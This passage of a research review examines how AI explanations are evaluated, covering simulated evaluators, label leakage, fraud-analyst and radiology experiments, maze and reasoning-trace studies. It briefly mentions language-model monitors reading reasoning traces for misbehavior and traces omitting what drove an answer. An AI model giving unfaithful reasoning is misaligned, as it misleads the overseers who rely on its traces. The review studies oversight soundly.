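Their pilot studies revealed some human difficulties that the agent doesn't capture. People struggled when the furniture had three or more features, so the final experiment used two. The wording of the instructions also affected people, though it can't affect the agent, which receives only numbers. When the researchers defined a positive importance score in detail, several participants mistook the definition for a strategy for answering and stopped learning from the feedback.

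Chen and colleagues point out that SimEvals can't show whether an explanation is faithful, and advise researchers to check that separately. For example, an agent would do very well with the rigged fraud display.

### A language model that reads the explanations

SimEvals needs a new agent for every explanation method. ConSim instead gives the explanations to a general-purpose language model, the simulator, which needs no further training. ConSim is designed for concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity as a set of themes. For a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one theme might be represented by the words "dentistry" and "teeth", with a rating of how strongly the theme counts for or against each profession.

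The prompt first describes the classification task and may list the important concepts for each class. It then shows 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. The simulator then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts, for which it gets no explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's test. The score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's.

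Poché and colleagues ranked five ways of finding concepts across four datasets. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, and two others also beat showing no explanation. Two older techniques, PCA and SVD, did worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

These results already gave reason for caution, because explanations improved GPT-4o-mini's score only when the researchers hid the class names, replacing "surgeon", for example, with "Class_0". When the prompt used the real names, adding explanations made no detectable difference.

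### High scores without explanations

Poché and Jourdan, who both worked on ConSim, repeated the experiment with new collaborators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They used six datasets and mainly the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. They found broadly the same ranking, with PCA and SVD again near the bottom. They also tested feature attributions and written rationales, and repeated the main comparison with three other open models.

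Interpreting the scores requires knowing how the researchers chose the texts. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = 0.5a + 0.5b$$

where $a$ is the share of the classifier's correct predictions that the simulator matches, and $b$ is the share of its errors that the simulator reproduces. A simulator that always gives the true label has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, it must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct prediction.

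On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations and none of the classifier's predictions. They could only classify the texts themselves, yet they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, probably because some texts are ambiguous enough to mislead both models or are mislabeled in the dataset. A high score therefore doesn't show that the simulator learned anything about the classifier from an explanation.

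The shortcut was clearest on IMDB film reviews. The simulators gave the true label for more than 90% of the texts even without examples or explanations. They matched the classifier only about half the time, as the formula predicts for a simulator that ignores the classifier.

Explanations had little effect on scores when the class names were visible. For three of the four simulators, the concept explanations raised the average score by about one to three points out of 100. Written rationales did not reliably raise any simulator's score. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four, scored lower on average with every kind of explanation.

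Explanations with very different content could also get the same score. In one test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. A sparse autoencoder, the best method in the replication, produced "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favor of it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

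Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mostly on their prior knowledge of the task. Instructing the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when their own answers differed generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful.

The researchers accept that they can't rule out another interpretation of the results, that the explanations contained little the simulator didn't already know. When explanations barely change the score, the test can't distinguish a useless explanation from one that the simulator ignored.

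People can take the same shortcut, but experimenters can choose a subject that participants know little about, such as imaginary aliens or rare birds. It is harder to find a public dataset that a language model knows nothing about.

### When the explanation gives away the hidden label

Hiding the class names was meant to stop the simulator from solving the task itself. Poché and colleagues tested whether it did with a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, which uses each class's name as its only concept. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon".

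With the real class names visible, this explanation's average score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. When the researchers replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", the simulator could use the same explanation to match Class_0 to surgeon and go back to classifying biographies by profession. The explanation then scored higher than every real method, with a lead of 0.022 over the sparse autoencoder, and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

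Part of the real methods' success may come from the same leak. The sparse autoencoder scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation in this test, but a concept made up of "D.D.S." and "teeth" also reveals which hidden class is "dentist". Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from this and how much from information about how the classifier behaves. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms and related words also reveal the classes.

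The researchers recommend that any test with hidden class names include an explanation that only leaks the labels. If a real method can't beat that explanation, the test hasn't shown that the method conveys anything more. They also recommend including more of the classifier's errors, so that it's harder for a simulator to score well by solving the task itself, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from memory. They advise using several simulators, preferably strong ones, reporting each one's results separately, and repeating the test often enough to estimate the size of any effect.

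The simulators tested had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without reasoning steps, so the results may not hold for the best current models. A stronger model might follow the explanations more closely, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

### Scores trained on human ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, took a different approach, training a network to predict the ratings that people would give. Their system, PASTA, works in three steps:

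1. Twenty-four people rated explanations of image classifiers on six questions, including whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves. The explanations came from 20 methods.
2. An existing vision-language model converted each explanation into a list of numbers. For a heatmap, it processed the photograph with the heatmap laid over it.
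3. A small network learned to predict the most common human rating from those numbers and the class label.

The researchers tested the network on images and explanation methods it had not seen in training. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The best version scored 0.47 for agreement with the most common rating of whether an explanation matched the rater's own, compared with 0.85 for a typical human rater. The scores for ease of understanding were 0.24 and 0.73. The human scores are probably somewhat inflated, because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common one.

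The more serious limitation is that PASTA predicts how plausible people will find an explanation, not how well they will perform with it. The researchers used the score to steer RISE, a heatmap method. With a small weight on the score, the heatmaps located objects slightly better. When the researchers optimized for the score alone, the heatmaps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the classifier's decision. A developer who optimized for predicted approval could therefore produce explanations that are more appealing but less informative about the model.

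A general-purpose language model can also rate explanations directly. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had a language model do this from the viewpoints of a manager, an end user and two kinds of specialist. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. The qualities it rated included faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue nobody can judge by looking at an explanation.

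### Simulated and human participants side by side

Besides SimEvals, several experiments have compared people with language models on the same or similar explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a published study. In the original study, participants rated how helpful explanations were, predicted whether an app would judge a driver over the alcohol limit or a chemical safe, and said how confident they were.

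The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. Qwen reproduced all the results on predictions, and the models did worst on confidence. Since the human study was already public, some of its results may have been in the models' training data.

The models were poor substitutes for a varied group of people. Treating each run of a model as a separate participant often gave results further from the human ones than averaging several runs did. Randomness in a model's output isn't the same as differences in skill or caution between people, so repeated runs of one model may not reproduce the split that Baer and colleagues found between people who learned to predict the AI and people who stayed close to chance.

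In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to identify iris flowers from their measurements, with and without explanations, and ran GPT-4o and a small Mistral model 38 times each on the same task. Explanations significantly changed the accuracy of people and of Mistral, but not of GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o could already identify the flowers from the measurements. GPT-4o still rated the explanations as far more useful than no explanation. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o's accuracy would have missed the effect on people.

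The broadest comparison is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, who adapted five human studies for 14 models. They compared only the ranking of the explanations, since a simulator can be wrong about everyone's accuracy and still put the explanations in the right order. If $\mu_i$ is people's average result with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the simulator's error for that explanation, the order of two explanations is safe whenever

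$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In one of the human studies, people scored 63.6% after learning from counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A simulator that overestimated both scores by 20 points would still rank them correctly. If it overestimated the first by 17 points and the second by 20, it would produce 80.6% and 81.4%, reversing the order. Simulators are therefore most reliable when one explanation is far better than another and least reliable when two are similarly good.

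In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 simulators produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Even this is modest evidence, because three explanations can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. The analysis also treats the human ranking as exact, although it comes from a small study that found small differences.

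GPT-5 did better at predicting opinions. When people rated how likely they were to watch a film after seeing one of six kinds of explanation for a recommendation, GPT-5's average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90. But willingness to follow a recommendation is a better measure of persuasion than of oversight.

### What a simulated reviewer doesn't do

The best argument for simulated participants is that they let researchers compare many more explanations than they could test on people. Researchers often choose the most popular methods for a user study, with little reason to think those will help. With a simulator, they can pick out the few worth testing, and may learn that an explanation lacks the necessary information before they pay any participants. Kenny and colleagues want simulators to reduce reliance on faithfulness scores and to complement experiments with people, not replace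 them.

If a well-trained agent with thousands of examples gains nothing from an explanation, a fraud analyst is unlikely to gain much from it either, though people may know things that the agent doesn't. A positive result is less conclusive, because it shows only that the explanation contains information a program can use.

A language model processes the whole prompt every time, whereas a human reviewer with 40 payments waiting may skip a long reasoning trace. The model also doesn't tire over many cases, and if each case starts from a fresh prompt, it doesn't come to trust a tool after a month of correct flags, as people can. Researchers could instruct a simulator to act tired or trusting, but they would need data from real reviewers to know how strong to make these effects.

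In most of these tests, the simulator predicts the model's output, so it could correctly predict every false fraud alarm the model raises without identifying any of them as false.

The objection mostly doesn't apply when the real reviewer is a language model, as in the OpenAI tests described earlier, where a model reads reasoning traces to look for misbehavior. If the company will use that same model as its monitor, the test measures the actual reviewer's performance. But it provides little evidence about how well a person would review the traces the monitor flags.

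## Do explanations improve decisions on realistic tasks?

Some studies that test explanations on practitioners have no condition in which participants see the AI's output without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study in which five anesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, either without AI or with both a model's prediction and an explanation.

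Two experiments on fraud review at the online merchant described earlier did include that arm. The same three professional analysts took part in both, but the experiments' conclusions about accuracy were opposite.

### When half the payments were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues used 1,300 real payments from November 2019, all with model scores in the uncertain range that the merchant sends to human review. They picked the payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 payments from the payment data alone and 200 from the data and the model's score. For the other 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest weights, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. Analysts could approve or decline a payment but could not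 escalate it.

| Shown to the analyst | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

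With the score, analysts were 15 seconds faster (p < 0.01) but 11 percentage points less accurate, hardly better than a coin flip. The drop in accuracy (p = 0.08) is significant only at the 10% threshold that Jesus and colleagues used, not at the usual 5%. Analysts were also significantly faster with each kind of explanation than with the data alone.

Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not significant even at the 10% level. The differences in time were not significant either. Amarasinghe and colleagues later misread the 2021 paper and described the accuracy gain as statistically significant.

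The three methods also explained the same score with quite different features. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the explanations. Analysts learn little about a particular payment from a feature that appears so often. They rated LIME significantly worse than the other two methods at helping them decide faster.

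### What a wrong decision costs

Besides treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad, accuracy ignores how much money each payment involves. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{honest, declined}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{honest}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

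Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$ in dollars. The researchers chose the other values from data and conversations with the analysts:

- $\lambda = 3$: an honest customer's future business is worth three times the current payment.
- $\beta = 0.5$: a declined customer abandons the purchase half the time.
- $\delta = 0.1$: a declined customer never comes back 10% of the time.
- $\alpha = 3$: an approved fraud costs three times its value, including the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper writes this as −3 because it is a loss.)

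Declining an honest payment therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value.

Suppose an analyst reviews four honest payments of $200, $300, $500 and $1,000 and one fraudulent payment of $400. The honest payments total $2,000, so the possible revenue is 4 × $2,000 = $8,000. If the analyst makes one mistake, accuracy is 80% whichever payment it involves, but PDR varies. Declining the $500 payment loses the merchant 0.8 × $500 = $400, for a PDR of 5%. Approving the fraudulent payment loses 3 × $400 = $1,200, for a PDR of 15%.

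These costs also determine how likely fraud must be before an analyst should decline a payment. If a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, approving it costs $3p$ times its value on average, and declining it costs $0.8(1-p)$ times its value. The two are equal at $p = 0.8/3.8$, or about 21%. An analyst who wants to protect revenue should decline any payment riskier than that, even though declining only those above 50% would maximize accuracy.

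### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

In the 2022 experiment, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. Each of the seven arms had 500 payments that the analysts had not seen before. Analysts could now escalate a payment, and the researchers assumed that a senior colleague would judge it correctly in another 600 seconds. Two arms used placebo explanations, one with randomly chosen features and the other with plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

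| Shown to the analyst | PDR | Seconds | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
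| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score made analysts both more accurate (p = 0.03) and faster (p = 0.0001). It hardly reduced the merchant's losses, though, because analysts declined fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which, at 600 seconds each, accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts' own work on each payment was therefore only about 6 seconds shorter.

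Explanations again made the work slower, by about 16 seconds with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in losses, accuracy or escalations between the score alone and any explanation method. Of all seven arms, LIME had the highest accuracy but also lost the merchant the most money, though these differences may be due to chance.

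Neither placebo led to measurably worse decisions than the real explanations. With random features, PDR was 9.0%, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the three real methods. Analysts took about as long to read irrelevant features as real ones.

All seven arms also had lower accuracy than the 85% an analyst would get by approving everything. Approving everything would lose the merchant about 13% of its possible revenue, if fraudulent and honest payments have the same average value. The merchant pays analysts to reduce these losses, and they did so by only a few percentage points.

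Analysts still became more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments with the data alone, 24% with the score, and at least another 10% with real explanations (p < 0.001). With placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information on the placebo screens as much worse than having no explanation, although those screens still showed the payment data and the score. So analysts could tell real explanations from placebos, but this made no detectable difference to their decisions.

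In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for two things that the list of weights did not provide: context for the features, such as how they had related to past decisions, and a screen that used the explanation to direct them to the relevant data.

### Why the conclusions about accuracy changed

The fraud rate explains part of the reversal, because it determines how much fraudulent and legitimate payments each count towards accuracy. If only 15% of payments in the 2021 experiment had been fraudulent, and analysts had still caught the same share of fraudulent payments and declined the same share of legitimate ones, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The 2021 paper found that analysts were most accurate with the data alone, but at this fraud rate they would have been more accurate with explanations.

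But in that calculation the score would still have lowered accuracy, whereas in 2022 it raised accuracy. The analysts must have judged payments differently when they saw the score, and it's unclear why. The option to escalate can't explain much, since they used it for only 2.2% of payments with the score. Chance may explain more. The 2021 experiment had only 200 payments in each arm without explanations, so the 11-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and more if each analyst's errors tend to cluster. The analysts also had more practice by 2022.

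People can also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided cancer detection, lists many laboratory studies in which people missed more targets as targets became rarer. An experiment that adds frauds or AI errors to save time may therefore overstate the share a reviewer would catch at work.

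The fraud analysts did not follow this pattern. Working from the data alone, they caught 36% of frauds in the 2021 experiment, when half the payments were fraudulent, and 49% in 2022, when 15% were. One possible reason is that they didn't adjust to the unusual fraud rate in 2021. With only the data, they approved about 74% of payments that year and 72% in 2022. Anyone who approves three quarters of a set in which half the payments are fraudulent can't get more than 75% right. If so, the 2021 experiment partly measured how badly the analysts' working habits fitted an artificial set of payments.

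### What three analysts can show

With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different arms, so they randomly assigned the payments instead. The analysts went through the arms in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue may account for some of the differences between arms.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also ran a regression on decision time that adjusted for the analyst and the value of the payment. The results were nearly the same as the simple averages. Analysts were 28 seconds faster with the score than without it, but adding SHAP explanations to the score slowed them by 16 seconds, and adding TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them by 14. Differences in which analyst got which payments therefore don't explain the slowdown. The study included all three analysts available for this merchant's system, so the result is directly relevant to whether the merchant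 should display these explanations. It is much weaker evidence about other fraud teams, because no adjustment can show how a different analyst would have reacted.

The finding on losses is also less precise than the one on time. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, and a few large payments can change PDR a lot. The gap between 8.9% with the score and 11.6% with LIME would matter to a merchant if it were real. The experiment found no evidence that explanations reduce losses, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The analysts also spent little time with each version and got no feedback on their decisions, which they said was an important difference from their real work.

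### Fairness explanations for parole decisions

The lists of weights in the fraud experiments mostly referred to data about the payment. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart of how biased the AI was, which gave reviewers information they could not get by studying the case more closely. A line marked how much more reliable the AI's recommendations to deny parole were for one racial group than for another, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to this gap. A reviewer could in principle use the chart to decide when to discount the AI's advice.

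The participants were 48 Americans with no special expertise: Black men, Black women, white men and white women in equal numbers. They saw profiles of parole candidates based on real criminal records from Florida, each with a photograph, and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers paired each criminal record with every combination of race and sex, so neither predicted who would reoffend. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart, in varying order.

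The simulated AI recommended parole for exactly half of the people who would reoffend and half of those who would not, so its advice was no better than chance. The researchers used a random number generator to make the charts and paired low-bias and high-bias charts equally often with good and bad advice. This prevented the AI from introducing a bias of its own, but participants also could not use the charts to work out which recommendations were wrong.

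For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction, and did the same for men and women. Both gaps shrank significantly:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | about 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | about 19 points |
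| AI advice and chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | about 14 points |

The last column shows the calculated average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often get three of one group right and two of the other, which is a gap of 25 points. These chance gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves that common measures of the differences between groups are too high for this reason, and that the error is largest when the groups are small.

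The observed gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as gaps produced by chance. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe the charts made anyone fairer. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

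The paper's other positive result has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates would reoffend, so if people are right 60% of the time overall, more than half of all their denials must be correct. The 45% average must therefore come from how the paper combined individual scores, for example by scoring anyone who granted everyone parole as zero. People would also be less likely to grant everyone parole over 32 decisions than over 8.

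Neither accuracy nor how often people agreed with the AI changed. Participants found the version with charts significantly harder to use, giving it an average usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they worked alone.

### Heatmaps that show where to look

The better evidence that explanations can help comes from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards, 14% of which had a defect such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect.

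Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of defective boards, compared with 82% for those with only the score. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and faultless boards, was 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for the score-only group. Both groups took about 5 seconds per board. Most workers with heatmaps also had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI, which scored 95.6%.

The share of defective boards was almost the same as the share of frauds in the 2022 experiment, so the base rate can't explain why explanations helped in one case and not in the other. A more likely reason is that a worker with a heatmap could look at the highlighted spot, compare it with the picture of the faultless board, and see at once whether a component was missing. The fraud analysts couldn't make a similar check with their lists of weights.

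The difference in quality between the two models may matter as much. The factory's AI was nearly always right, while fraud analysts see only the payments their model is unsure about, so even a faithful explanation may not help them much. Nobody has tested the two reasons separately, for instance by giving factory workers heatmaps from a much weaker model.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% without heatmaps to 83.8% with them, and radiologists again took no longer. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions when they had heatmaps, compared with 68% when they did not. They found 90.4% of the lesions in both conditions.

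They also followed the AI more often. With heatmaps, they accepted 82% of its correct predictions, up from 72%, but overruled only 51% of its wrong ones, down from 58%. In the factory, workers overruled 97% of the wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86% without them. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, which is too few to tell whether heatmaps generally help experts catch an AI's mistakes.

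## Do explanations help people find errors made by language models and agents?

Heatmaps probably helped the factory workers because a glance at the highlighted spot was enough to check the AI's judgment. A language model's explanation is usually several paragraphs long, and an agent's record of its actions can be far longer. Checking either one takes effort, which the reviewer can always avoid by accepting the answer.

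### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice that depends on the effort and benefits of each option. A reviewer can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort but risks an error. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. The researchers think many earlier experiments found no reduction because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the tasks. For example, to check an AI's argument about a passage, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

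The experiments used mazes because finding a way through a large maze is hard, but checking a drawn path is easy. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. The main version of the explanation was a colored line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

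Across five experiments, 731 people took part. The first four changed one cost or benefit at a time:

- Size of the maze: the line did not measurably reduce overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it did on mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected it to help on the middle size too.
- Form of the explanation: some people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They over-relied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation.
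- Visibility of the error: in one version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people did.
- Pay: people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

The pay result is consistent with how much people could gain by checking. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking perfectly adds an average of 10 cents on a 50-cent maze and a fifth of a cent on a 1-cent maze. In the fifth experiment, people also valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

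The line reduced overreliance but the list of directions did not, even though both describe the same path and so would get the same faithfulness score if it were computed from the path.

However, these explanations made errors unusually easy to find. The explanation for every wrong suggestion visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who checked carefully would notice. Reasoning traces may not reveal an error this way, since the hint tests showed that they can leave out what drove the answer.

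### Six layouts for the same reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts for reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5. The 50 participants, recruited in university courses, each worked on arithmetic, factual or logic problems. The researchers kept only problems GPT-5 had solved correctly in every layout, then inserted a single error into some of the reasoning traces. Participants picked the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

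The table counts "could not tell" as raising an alarm. The column for locating the error covers only participants who named a step.

| Layout | Errors detected | False alarms on correct traces | Faulty step located | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
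| Several attempts and a majority answer | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but verify answers better with plain step-by-step traces. The counts support part of this conclusion. People located the faulty step far more often in plain traces than in plans or templates, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. But they did nearly as well with a series of subproblems.

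Plain traces did not help people notice that something was wrong. Detection was above 90% in every layout, including the direct answer, and d′ was 2.9 for the direct answer and 2.8 for the plain trace. Plain traces had the lowest false alarm rate, but the difference between 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24 could easily be due to chance.

The preference for structure is also slight. Plans beat plain traces by only two votes, and the plain trace got the most votes for making errors easiest to detect. Votes and performance differed most clearly for subproblems, which got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong and for encouraging critical evaluation, but also had the highest rate of false alarms.

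Detection was probably so high because the task was easy. Each participant saw the same problem in all six layouts, one after another, so anyone who had worked out the answer once could recognize a wrong one in any layout. These problems resemble the small mazes, where people could do the task themselves and the explanation made little difference. Locating an error may still help someone who has to correct the answer, but a reviewer who only accepts or rejects the answer doesn't need to know where the error is.

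### Visual puzzles and logic questions

On harder tasks, the same kind of written explanation can have very different effects. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested people on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In a visual puzzle, a grid of shapes follows hidden rules, and the participant picks the missing shape from eight options.

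The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

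In the other two experiments, a separate group of 20 students received each kind of support. The AI got four of the ten questions wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the correct one. In the table, "probabilities" means that participants saw the probability the model assigned to each option.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
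|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, participants corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers when shown explanations and 30 of 80 when shown probabilities. The first version of the paper took this as evidence that fluent explanations hide an AI's errors, and called the differences in this recovery rate highly significant. But it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. A test across the four groups that saw the AI's answer gave p = 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. A later revision describes the differences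 as not statistically significant and concludes that no single kind of support is always best.

The first experiment also provides little evidence that explanations make people miss errors. When a participant's initial answer differed from a wrong AI answer, 33.7% of answers were correct both before and after the explanation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

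Error recovery is also a stricter measure than error detection, because participants have to reject the wrong answer and then find the right one. People working alone solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles in the second experiment, so some may have doubted the AI's answer and then picked another wrong one. The probabilities may have helped people find the right answer by showing which option the model ranked next. A reviewer who can reject or escalate an answer wouldn't need that help.

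On the logic questions, explanations from the language model helped participants follow more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than with the answer alone, but participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to use when the problem is also written. A reader can compare each claim about an argument with the argument's text, but must translate a description of shapes back into the picture, much like the written directions for the mazes. This account is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their AI models and in the quality of the explanations. The probabilities were also less informative on the logic questions, because the model often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

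### Evidence without a verdict

An explanation usually contains both material that a reviewer can check and the AI's own conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two in fact-checking experiments, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker also searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

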